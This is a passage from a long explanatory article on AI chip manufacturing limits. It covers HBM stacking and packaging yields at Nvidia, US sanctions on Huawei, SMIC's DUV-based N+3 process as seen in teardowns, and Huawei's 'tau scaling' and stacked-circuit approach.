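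The alternative is to make each stack taller. Manufacturers have already relaxed the industry standard for stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres to fit 16 layers of memory. A standard wafer is also 775 micrometres thick, and the stack has to be level with the compute die beside it. According to Patel and colleagues, 20 layers would require thinner dies and smaller gaps between them, and the industry may stop at 16 instead. They also report that HBM failures are the most common cause of processor failures in data centres.

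Every layer also adds a chance of failure. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, 89% of twelve-layer stacks and 85% of sixteen-layer stacks. Real yields fall faster, because small misalignments that are harmless in a few layers add up over many. According to 董, Gelsinger therefore thinks the best height is only two to four layers.

In 2026, though, price and supply have been more pressing problems than geometry. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. At the four largest American designers of AI chips, HBM rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while compute dies stayed near 13%, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. By Somala's figures, these companies spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and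 $32 billion in 2025.

HBM also needs a lot of silicon. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said in June that HBM takes about four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory and may account for more than 85% of the silicon in an AI processor, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *伯恩斯坦资深分析师*. A rough calculation for Rubin supports the 85% figure. Its eight stacks of twelve memory dies, at about 120 square millimetres per die, contain about 11,500 square millimetres of silicon, compared with 1,600 for its two compute dies.

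New memory factories won't help soon. Andrew Feldman, head of the chipmaker Cerebras, said that HBM prices had risen four- or fivefold and that a new plant costs $4 billion and takes five years to build, according to 虎嗅's *Cerebras完成史上最大半导体IPO* (2026). Feldman has an interest in criticizing HBM because he sells processors without it. But Bernstein, which has no such product, also expects the price of HBM4, the generation in Rubin, to triple to $53 a gigabyte. At that price, Rubin's 288 gigabytes would cost about $15,000, and the terabyte in the original Rubin Ultra about $54,000.

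Nvidia seems to be cutting Rubin Ultra's memory. A few days after Bloomberg's story about Liao, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions with much less memory because of the shortage. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from twelve layers per stack to eight. If each layer holds 4 gigabytes, eight such stacks would store 256 gigabytes, a quarter of the original plan and slightly less than Rubin has.

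Removing layers reduces how much a stack can store, but it needn't reduce how fast data can leave it, which depends mainly on the wires at the bottom. Nvidia is right to keep that speed, because a language model has to read its active parameters from memory to produce each new piece of text, and the processor often waits for them. At 22 terabytes per second, Rubin needs about 13 milliseconds to read its whole memory once. With the cut, however, customers would need at least four packages to hold a one-terabyte model, where one would have been just enough.

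### Yield

Splitting a processor into several dies began as a way around the reticle limit, but it also wastes less silicon. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

$$Y = e^{-A D}$$

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Take 0.1 defects per square centimetre as an illustration. About 45% of dies of 8 square centimetres would be perfect, but only 20% of dies twice that size. A manufacturer that tests small dies first and joins the good ones therefore gets more than twice as many complete processors from the same wafer. In practice Nvidia can also sell imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. The H100 has 144 processing blocks, of which customers get 132.

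Assembly reduces this advantage. The original Rubin Ultra design put 20 main parts on one package: four compute dies and 16 HBM stacks. If, for example, each part is placed successfully 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 90% of the packages work. At 99% per part, about 82% work. The smaller design has ten parts, so about 95% of its packages would work at the higher success rate and 90% at the lower one.

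A failure at this stage is expensive because the package already holds working parts. If each part has a 99% yield, HBM costs $53 a gigabyte and nothing can be salvaged, every good four-die package with a terabyte of memory would have to cover about $12,000 of scrapped HBM. Two packages with half as many dies and half as much memory each would have to cover about $5,700 between them, because each failure would scrap fewer parts, even though the parts are no more reliable.

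Cerebras's current processor shows that defects don't set a fixed maximum size. It is a single piece of silicon cut from almost an entire wafer, with four trillion transistors and an area of 46,225 square millimetres, 54 times the reticle limit. At the defect density above, it would have about 46 defects, and by the formula a perfect one would practically never occur. Cerebras therefore includes spare cores and wiring that bypasses the faulty ones. It also uses extra steps to connect neighbouring exposures. But the processor keeps data in 44 gigabytes of SRAM on the wafer, less than a sixth of Rubin's memory. Huang prefers HBM because it suits a wider range of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains why SRAM isn't here to eat HBM's* (2026). Physics therefore allows a very large processor, but Nvidia finds it difficult to make one that is also surrounded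 by HBM and cheap enough to sell in the millions.

### What the "avalanche" could be

Liao said that "once they cross that physical limit, there will be an avalanche". He may have meant a sudden collapse in yield. Under the assembly formula, yield falls smoothly as parts are added, provided the chance of success per part stays the same. At 99% per part, 40 parts still give 67% good packages. Warping could lower that chance as packages grow. If a small increase in length bent the package enough to reduce success per part from 99% to 95%, the yield of a 20-part package would fall from 82% to 36%.

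Another possible meaning is runaway cost, which would follow from the same drop in yield. The cost of each good package is the total cost divided by the yield, so each one would become 2.3 times as expensive.

The third reading, from 快科技, is that the whole industry will halt. China Daily suggested something similar with the phrase "insurmountable physical limits". Liao's claim in The Star is narrower, that the avalanche comes when companies cross the limit on dies and HBM. The whole industry would stop only if there were also no other way to build faster systems, and Liao himself is working on one.

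The words therefore best fit a collapse in yield and the resulting rise in cost. A chip engineer might also have been thinking of "avalanche breakdown", in which current surges through a semiconductor once the voltage passes a threshold. Chinese has the same word for this and for a snow avalanche. But the published quotation is a translation, so this remains a guess.

The Rubin Ultra reports suggest a less dramatic course. If they are right, Nvidia found the four-die package too hard to manufacture and changed the design at least a year before launch. Companies make trial packages before committing to volume production, so they usually discover bad yields while they can still change their plans. The risk is greater for a company that has to place its orders early. *YouTube Research* (bsbarkur, 2026), a set of notes on an interview with Huang, reports that Nvidia had disclosed about $100 billion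 of purchase commitments to suppliers by April. Discovering a packaging failure after placing such orders could be very expensive for the company, though that alone would not mean an industry-wide halt.

### Growth beyond one package

Huang gave much of Nvidia's answer before Liao spoke. In a 2024 interview, he said he hoped to double or triple performance every year "at scale, not at chip", and that no physical law prevented a data centre from growing to a million chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋:AI数据中心可扩展至百万芯片*. He hoped to do this through faster links, software and numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits doubles how many parameters fit into a stack of HBM, which helps with Liao's memory problem, though Nvidia is already down to 4 bits.

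TSMC is also planning larger packages. When it introduced A13 in April 2026, it said that it was producing packages of 5.5 reticles and planned one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. Such plans call for some scepticism, because TSMC had announced a 9.5-reticle package for 2027 a year earlier, and Nvidia still reportedly gave up a design of 7.5 to 8 reticles for that year.

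Nvidia's more immediate option is to put two smaller packages on the same board. Zuhair described this arrangement in the spring in *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*, and Wccftech expected it to preserve the performance Nvidia had promised. However, data that would have stayed within one package now has to travel further, over a connection with much less bandwidth, which also uses more energy per bit. Inside a Blackwell package, the two dies exchange 10 terabytes per second, while the whole package has 1.8 terabytes per second for traffic with other processors. Work that divides cleanly between processors suffers little, but a model whose parts constantly exchange results can slow down considerably.

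The larger rack meant to hold these processors, which Nvidia calls Kyber, has run into trouble too. It was designed for 144 packages of four dies each, or 576 dies, four times as many as today's racks hold. That matches the promise of at least four times the performance relayed by Particle.news' *Nvidia Demos Rubin Ultra Tray With 1TB HBM4E*. With two-die packages, the rack would hold only 288 dies. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped to 2028 because of problems with the large circuit board in its middle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). The delay would leave Nvidia in 2027 without a proven way to link more Rubin Ultra processors than its current racks can hold.

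Optical links could relieve some of this. At the speeds Nvidia uses, copper cables work over only a metre or two, so the most tightly connected processors have to share a rack. Light can carry the same data much further. Gelsinger expects the shift from copper to optics to reach its turning point in 2028 or 2029. In the paper that ZeR0 translated, Huawei's He Tingbo also expects optical links, together with vertical stacking, to increase the integration of AI hardware more than a hundredfold by 2035. If that forecast is right, Nvidia can use the same techniques to grow past the limits of a flat package.

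Huang himself said on BG2 in October that land, power and construction would be the main bottleneck for AI in 2027. One of the hosts cited a market estimate that companies had announced demand for about 50 gigawatts of chips, with sites and electricity for only 35 to 40. In March Huang had said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including roughly $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and the building. His view suits Nvidia, because he argues that customers short of electricity will choose the processors that do the most work per watt, which he says are Nvidia's.

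Other experts disagree about how serious the power shortage is. Rasgon calculated that US generating capacity would have to grow by about 5% a year for a decade, which power industry analysts consider impossible. Dylan Patel thinks data centres can bypass the grid with fuel cells and turbines adapted from aircraft engines, according to Longport. In the April interview, Huang was relaxed about shortages in packaging, HBM and optics, and said suppliers "swarm" each one until it disappears after a year or two. By October he said substrates and optics were limiting supply, and the gap between orders and deliveries would be hard to close for several years.

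A limit on package size therefore partly limits Nvidia's systems. If the reports are accurate, Rubin Ultra has already lost half its dies and most of its planned memory because of it, and linking more packages together can't fully make up for the loss until Kyber or something like it works. In the longer run, Nvidia can keep adding packages as long as its customers can pay for them and find the electricity. Smaller packages make both harder, because each unit of work then needs more links and more energy to move data.

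## What US sanctions cut off and what China makes instead

Nvidia has trouble building larger packages even though it can buy TSMC's best silicon and, in Epoch AI's model, about half of the world's HBM. Huawei once had similar access. According to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a teardown report by Ahmad and Wagner (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one on its first EUV node and, with Apple, among the first on its 5nm node, N5. The US government took that access away in stages, often to close a gap left by an earlier rule.

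### The sanctions, step by step

On 16 May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 affiliates on its Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell them anything covered by US export rules, and the department's policy was to refuse applications. Huawei lost Google's apps for new phones and its normal supply of American chips and chip-design software. But the rules generally covered a product made abroad only if controlled American content exceeded 25% of its value. TSMC's chips fell below that threshold, so TSMC kept making them for Huawei.

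The department closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which can cover goods made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. In May 2020 it extended the rule to chips that Huawei designed and a foreign foundry made on American equipment. Every advanced foundry uses such equipment, so TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last deliveries by mid-September. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by others, which stopped Huawei from buying a rival's processor instead. Qualcomm could still supply chips for Huawei's flagship phones, but only 4G versions.

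The US added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020, with a policy of refusing licences for equipment needed only to make chips at nodes of 10nm and below. In October 2022 it extended its controls to all of China, restricting the most powerful AI processors, equipment for making advanced memory, and equipment for making logic chips at 16nm-class nodes and below. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it began to require licences for the most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

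In December 2024, the US extended its export controls to HBM. It again used the foreign direct product rule to cover goods made abroad, in this case the stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. The same package restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 more entities to the Entity List. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before the controls took effect.

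Huawei also got around the earlier rules. According to Epoch AI, it bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, which has denied doing business with Huawei. At the 2020 price estimate for 7nm, that sum would buy more than 50,000 wafers. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI processor of 2025, found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

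In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks, according to *从零重构硬核突围 中国"芯"迭代升级中* (2025) from Huanqiu, a Chinese state-linked news site. The earlier restrictions on Huawei, chipmaking equipment and HBM still applied in 2026. On 16 November 2026, as Stan reported, the US also moved to restrict remote access to American AI chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies could rent when they couldn't buy them.

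Liao talked to Zhang about the hardships Huawei faced after the cut-off, but neither The Star nor DeepTech gives details. DeepTech does report him saying that, in general, hardware changes are extremely expensive and getting a new design made in silicon takes up to 18 months. A design also depends on the dimensions of one foundry's process, so Huawei could not have SMIC make its TSMC designs unchanged. Huawei took about three years to return with a flagship phone chip of its own, the Kirin 9000S, in 2023. Eric Xu, also known as Xu Zhijun, has said that engineers developed hundreds of chips under severe constraints during those years, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain growth* (2026).

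### Printing fine lines without EUV

SMIC prints its finest layers using DUV light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a *k₁* just under 0.27, about the best a factory can achieve, the resolution formula gives lines 38 nanometres wide with equal gaps between them, so the smallest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) is about 76 nanometres. The wires nearest the transistors must be much closer together.

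Splitting the pattern over several exposures works only if the machine aligns each exposure almost perfectly, so that its lines fall in the gaps left by the last. For its tightest layers, SMIC appears to use a different method called self-aligned double patterning. The factory prints a row of temporary ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges, leaving two thin walls where each one stood. This doubles the number of lines and halves their pitch without a second exposure that has to line up with the first.

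The factory can repeat the process using these walls as the ridges. This is called quadruple patterning, and it reduces a printed pitch of 130 nanometres to 32.5. The walls form continuous lines, so the factory still has to cut them to length with further exposures, which do need accurate alignment. At this pitch, a 4-nanometre error in placing a cut is about an eighth of the distance to the next wire.

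Small errors in the film or the ridges also carry over into the final pattern. In the tightest layer of a Huawei chip, Ahmad and Wagner found wires whose widths alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, and trenches that narrowed towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Extra steps also reduce yield. If each added step leaves 99.9% of the dies intact, a hundred steps leave only about 90% intact. The added steps also take up equipment time, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers.

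### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns found

SMIC does not announce its advanced nodes, so outsiders learn about them by taking apart Huawei's products. TechInsights first found N+2 in the Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (TechInsights, 2025) showed that a Huawei laptop's processor still used N+2, despite rumours of a 5nm-class successor. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, December 2025) identified the successor, N+3, by measuring structures in the Kirin 9030, the chip in the Mate 80 Pro Max. It judged N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm-class process, still "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung.

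Ahmad and Wagner published the most detailed open measurements in June 2026. Their team sliced through the chip in two directions, across the transistors' fins and across their gates, and imaged the slices with an electron microscope. The team did the same to a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7nm-class process that uses some EUV. The N+2 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they reported, and the density figure assumes that only cell size changed.

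| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors from which designers assemble logic. SMIC has made its cells denser partly by changing their layout. For example, its N+3 process puts electrical contacts directly on top of the active part of the transistor, while TSMC's N6 puts them to one side. N+3's cells are slightly denser than those of N6, which uses EUV. But N6 entered production in 2020, about five years before the Kirin 9030. This is consistent with the five-year gap that Fortune (2026) gave for Huawei and SMIC together.

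The headline of the SemiAnalysis report compares N+3 with a much newer process, Intel's 18A. The lowest metal layer has a tighter pitch in the Kirin 9030 (32.5 nanometres) than in Intel's Panther Lake laptop chips (36 nanometres), yet N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A. Density depends on the size of a cell, which is determined mainly by its height and the distance between gates, not by the pitch of one wiring layer. At a chip conference in 2025, Intel reported a gate pitch of 50 nanometres and a height of 160 nanometres for the densest 18A cells. Multiplying gate pitch by height shows that a Kirin 9030 cell takes up about 62% more area for the same transistors. That accounts for almost the whole gap, because if N+3 is 38% less dense than 18A, then 18A is 61% denser than N+3.

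The placement of the power wires explains part of the difference in cell height. In the Kirin 9030, every row of cells has power wires 55 nanometres wide along its edges, more than twice the width of the signal wires between them. Intel has moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, so its signal wires can be further apart in a smaller cell. Intel credits this with a density gain of roughly 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, so most of the gap must have other causes, including the gate-all-around transistors and EUV.

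The comparison also mixes two versions of Intel's process. The 36-nanometre pitch comes from Panther Lake, which uses many larger, faster cells, while the 38% refers to Intel's densest cells. 18A supports a pitch of 32 nanometres, so Intel could match SMIC's wiring.

N+3 costs more than N6 for similar density, and the older process hurts the phones' performance and efficiency. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030 Pro level with Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or about five times as much per watt. SMIC's process explains only part of that gap, since Huawei's core designs also trail Apple's.

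SMIC can still fit more transistors into the same area. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a future N+4 process could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5, and that an N+5 with power wires on the back of the chip could reach 164 million. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning in more layers, and each extra step would leave less margin for error. Nvidia's Rubin already uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

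### Memory, machines, software and capacity

HBM is currently the tightest constraint on Huawei's AI processors. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI. CXMT's technology is about two generations behind the leaders'. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026 but that domestic HBM will be enough for only 240,000. Another 430,000 would use leftover foreign stacks and HBM smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM. The smuggling estimates are speculative because they are based on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

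The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs. Xu said in September 2025 that this processor would use HBM developed by Huawei, according to China Business News' *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025), but Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper kind used in phones. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but only half the bandwidth, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. This evidence is circumstantial, and CXMT may have built something in between. Either way, Huawei can ship processors without conventional HBM, but they are slower at tasks that read a lot of memory.

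If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI splits this gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM, but it gets about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte because Huawei's silicon is weaker. Nvidia's output is therefore still about 100 times as large.

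That weakness stems from lithography. Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said in late September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV machines and that its manufacturers are working towards EUV, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines to make a difference until after 2030.

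Equipment for stacking finished dies is easier to get. US controls don't cover most of the machines that align, bond and polish wafers, though they do cover the machines that fill vertical copper connections. The Dutch company Besi, which makes bonding machines, got about 27% of its revenue from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi doesn't say how much of that is tied to Huawei, but the pattern is consistent with Chinese companies buying the equipment they still can. China also has decades of experience packaging other countries' chips. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonding machine in March 2026.

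Huawei has also had to replace chip-design software. In 2022 the US restricted tools for designing some of the most advanced chips. In 2025 it imposed much wider restrictions on China, then lifted them less than two months later as part of a trade deal over rare earths. Lifting them didn't help Huawei, which was still on the Entity List. Huawei designed the Kirin 9030 without access to the main American tools, and a university team in Beijing has built a prototype program for Huawei's stacked circuits. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin 9030, while TSMC offers both dense and fast ones. They suspect that a smaller customer base and more limited software explain the difference.

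Yu said that advanced production in China "remains very limited" and that phone chips and Ascend processors compete for it. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of phone-sized dies work. At the same defect density, only about 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in an Ascend 950 would work, and each processor needs two. By a rough calculation, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would then take about 42,000 wafers, while 20 million phone chips the size of the Kirin 9030 would take about 64,000. Phones could therefore easily use more of the wafers than AI processors do, and the stacked Kirin 9050 Pro in Huawei's newest phones needs more silicon than the 9030.

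SMIC may not remain the only source. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government is making it license its N+2 and N+3 processes to a domestic competitor, Hua Hong. This would add capacity and make sanctions against SMIC alone less effective, but the new factories would still need DUV machines and other controlled equipment.

### Does the new Kirin contain nothing American?

Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro in September 2026 and said it had no American parts, according to the headline of a report by Amir (*Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, 2026). *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro το νέο της chip χωρίς αμερικανική τεχνολογία* (iGuRu.gr, 2026) described a more limited claim, that Huawei had designed the processor cores, graphics unit and AI unit itself. The more limited claim is plausible, since Huawei has used its own core and graphics designs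 for several generations.

The claim is much weaker if it covers manufacturing. Huawei has not named the manufacturer, though most observers assume it is SMIC. 24 Канал's *Huawei выпустила процессор Kirin без компонентов из США* (2026) reported that SMIC made the previous generation with ASML's machines and American equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research, bought before the October 2022 controls. The article isn't fully reliable, because it wrongly says that N+3 belongs to TSMC. But there is no sign that SMIC has replaced all its American equipment, and an advanced line uses hundreds of machines. A teardown can't settle the question, because a finished chip doesn't show who built the machines that made it.

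Huawei had already said in 2019 that its Mate 30 Pro phone had no American parts, but journalists and independent researchers soon found some, according to 24 Канал. Huawei's phones have certainly continued to use parts from other foreign countries. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung memory in the Kirin 9030 Pro's package, and both Samsung and CXMT memory in the 16-gigabyte phones.

US law uses a stricter test than Huawei's claim does. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made with American equipment can fall under US export controls even if it contains nothing American. TSMC used American equipment to make Huawei's chips in 2020, and the Kirin 9050 Pro was probably made with it too.

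### Two complete supply chains

Liao thinks each side needs its own complete supply chain "to survive". He compares the industry to an 18-level pagoda. According to DeepTech, he said that the weakest level limits the whole. If so, a country that makes 17 levels itself and imports the last still depends on whoever sells it. Huawei's experience supports him. In 2020 it had competitive designs and plenty of customers, but losing one foundry took it out of the high end of the phone market for three years.

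The idea predates the interview. A Chinese text from 2023, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, urged the country to concentrate its resources on a domestic chip production chain so that leading companies would no longer face repeated embargoes. It also recommended using China's huge market as leverage while continuing to cooperate where possible. The 2025 rare-earths deal shows that such leverage exists, since the US gave up its wider software controls within weeks.

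The deal also suggests an alternative to Liao's conclusion. If each side controls something the other needs, both may hesitate to cut off supplies, so neither has to make everything itself. A complete chain is also expensive, because each side has to repeat the other's research and spread the cost over fewer customers. But Huawei can hardly rely on mutual restraint, because its suppliers have been off limits since 2020.

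Huawei's leaders credit the sanctions with speeding up China's chip industry. Xu has said that they unintentionally strengthened the country's supply chain, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, jokingly told *The New York Times* in October 2026 to "pass on our thanks" to Donald Trump. The claim is plausible because Huawei's orders and its engineers' feedback, which helped TSMC improve its newest nodes before 2020, have since gone to SMIC, which had never had such a demanding customer at the leading edge. Huawei now spends more than $27 billion a year on research and development. CXMT also has a guaranteed buyer for HBM that might otherwise have struggled against South Korean products. But the Chinese government was already subsidising chipmakers heavily by 2014, so the sanctions don't explain all of the growth.

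Others think the sanctions work. On ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire disputed Jensen Huang's remark that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Both men have a stake in the question. McGuire served in the Biden White House, which wrote many of the controls, and Huang wants permission to sell to China. Huawei's phone chips are better evidence. Savov and Wu (2024) wrote in December 2024 that Huawei's progress was stalling, and its flagship phones did stay on N+2 for more than two years. N+3 ended the stall, but the 2025 Kirin 9030 is still about 18% less dense than the chip in Huawei's last TSMC-made flagship, launched in 2020, based on Ahmad and Wagner's figure of about 138 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's N5 process.

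The sanctions have therefore set Huawei back at least five years in manufacturing, but they have also given its Chinese suppliers the customer they lacked. Whether the US gains in the long run depends on how soon those suppliers can make good enough HBM and lithography machines, because the controls will be much less effective once they can. HBM is likely to come first, and lithography is probably out of reach until after 2030, so Huawei has to try to improve performance by arranging its transistors differently.

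## Huawei's alternative of shorter signal paths and stacked circuits

He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the company's plan in Shanghai on 25 May 2026 at ISCAS, an academic conference on circuits. She argued that smaller transistors were valuable mainly because they saved time, by switching faster and shortening the distance signals travelled between them. A company that can't shrink its transistors can therefore look for other ways to save time. "Losing geometric scaling does not mean losing time scaling," she said, according to KrASIA's *Huawei proposes “Tau scaling law” to extend chip advances beyond Moore’s law*.

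Her paper appeared the same day on ChinaXiv, a preprint server run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A second version followed on 3 July with more test data and engineering detail.

The argument leaves out cost. Under Moore's law, chipmakers could expect more transistors for the same money, whereas Huawei's main technique needs a second die, which adds cost.

### What tau measures, and whether it is a law

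Engineers use the Greek letter tau (τ) for the time a circuit takes to respond to a change. In the simplest case, where a capacitance *C* charges through a resistance *R*, tau equals *R* × *C*, the time the voltage takes to get about 63% of the way to its final value. The speech started from this formula, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026). He Tingbo's paper extends the term to four levels. The time scales in the table come from Global Semi Research.

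| Level | What tau measures | Time scale | Main ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | How long a transistor takes to switch | Picoseconds | Faster channels, less resistance and capacitance around them |
| Circuit | How long a signal takes along its path | Nanoseconds | Better conductors, shorter wires, stacking |
| Chip | How long computing and fetching data take | Microseconds | Processor design, caches, links within the chip |
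| System | How long chips take to exchange messages and synchronise | Up to seconds | Simpler protocols and better network layouts |

Only the first two are time constants in the strict sense. Delays in a chip or a data centre also depend on queues, software and the work the machine is doing. The paper expresses total tau as a function of the four levels without specifying the function, so nobody could calculate a total from it.

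It also gives a rule for progress from one generation to the next:

$$\tau_{n+1} = \frac{\tau_n}{\alpha}$$

Huawei puts α at about 1.3 per year for phones, 1.5 for self-driving systems and up to 10 for AI. The paper says these values come from production experience, but it doesn't publish the tau measurements behind them. The clock speeds it does publish rise more slowly than 1.3 implies. The fastest core in Huawei's phone chips went from 2.6 gigahertz in 2023 to 2.75 in 2025, or about 3% a year, and Huawei plans to reach 4 in 2029, or about 10% a year. Growth of 30% a year from 2025 would bring it to nearly 8 by then. Phones also improve through extra cores and larger caches, so 1.3 may describe overall performance, but then it doesn't measure any particular delay. For AI, the paper says that total computing power has grown about a millionfold in ten years. That is a factor of four a year,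 and much of it came from using more chips.

The Tau Scaling Law is a design principle with company targets attached, whereas Moore's law began as an observation about a countable quantity. Huawei (2026) called it a "new guiding principle" in the announcement. Ahmad and Wagner point out that engineers elsewhere already call the approach system-technology co-optimization. The principle can still be useful because it lets process engineers and network designers discuss improvements in the same unit, and an improvement counts only if the whole system finishes sooner.

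### Why a shorter wire is more than proportionally faster

Suppose a wire has resistance *r* and capacitance *c* per unit of length. A wire of length *L* then has a total resistance of *rL* and a total capacitance of *cL*. The charge that fills the far end has to pass through all of the resistance, while the charge for the near end passes through almost none, so on average it meets about half. The delay is therefore roughly

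$$t \approx \tfrac{1}{2} (rL)(cL) = \tfrac{1}{2} r c L^2$$

A copper wire 40 nanometres wide and 80 tall might reasonably have a resistance of 12.5 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. A signal would then take about 12.5 picoseconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre and 1,250 to travel a full millimetre. At 2.75 gigahertz a clock cycle lasts 364 picoseconds, so travelling the full millimetre would take more than three cycles.

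Splitting a square block of circuitry into two equal layers and stacking them halves its footprint, so each side shrinks to 1/√2, or about 71%, of its original length. If the wires shrink by the same proportion, a typical wire becomes about 29% shorter. Its delay, which is proportional to the square of its length, falls by half.

Designers don't leave long wires plain, though. They break them up with signal boosters called repeaters or buffers. With *k* repeaters that each take a time *t_b*, the delay becomes

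$$t \approx k\,t_b + \frac{r c L^2}{2k}$$

Too few repeaters leave long slow segments, and too many waste time in the repeaters themselves. The best number gives

$$t \approx L\sqrt{2\,r\,c\,t_b}$$

which grows only in proportion to the length. With repeaters of 10 picoseconds each, the millimetre of wire needs about 11 of them and takes about 224 picoseconds. After folding it needs 8 and takes 158. The delay falls by 29%, not by half, but the chip also saves the area and power of three repeaters.

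This derivation rests on four assumptions that are only approximately true: the circuit divides evenly, every wire shrinks in proportion to the block, the wires keep their thickness, and crossing from one die to the other takes no time. A wire between two neighbouring gates stays as long as before because the gates haven't shrunk, and every crossing adds some resistance and capacitance. But a designer can choose which gates to place above each other and so shorten the most important wires by much more than 29%.

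Huawei's figures for the reduction in wiring are in the expected range. The May paper reports about 30% less wire in a representative core, though Silicon Semiconductor says this refers to the wiring that distributes the clock. In September, He Tingbo said the reduction was typically 20% in a core and up to 70% on some of the slowest paths, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026).

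A signal's delay comes from transistors as well as wires. Huawei's clock speed rose from 2.75 to 3.1 gigahertz with the first folded chip, which shortened each clock cycle by 11%. If folding cut wire delay by 29% and changed nothing else, wires must have accounted for just under 40% of the delay on the slowest path, which is plausible.

SRAM should gain more because wiring and communication cause over 70% of the delay in a one-megabit array, according to Huawei. By the formulas above, folding such an array should raise its speed by 26% with repeaters everywhere, or 54% with none. Huawei claims a gain of over 40%.

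### How LogicFolding splits a circuit

A processor moves in time with its clock. Small storage cells called flip-flops hold the data at each tick, and the gates between them work out the next values. Every signal has to travel from one flip-flop through the gates to the next before the following tick, so the time between ticks must satisfy

$$T \geq t_{gates} + t_{wires} + t_{margin}$$

on every path. The slowest, or critical, path sets the clock speed for the whole block. The margin is needed partly because the clock signal itself reaches different places at slightly different moments, an error called skew.

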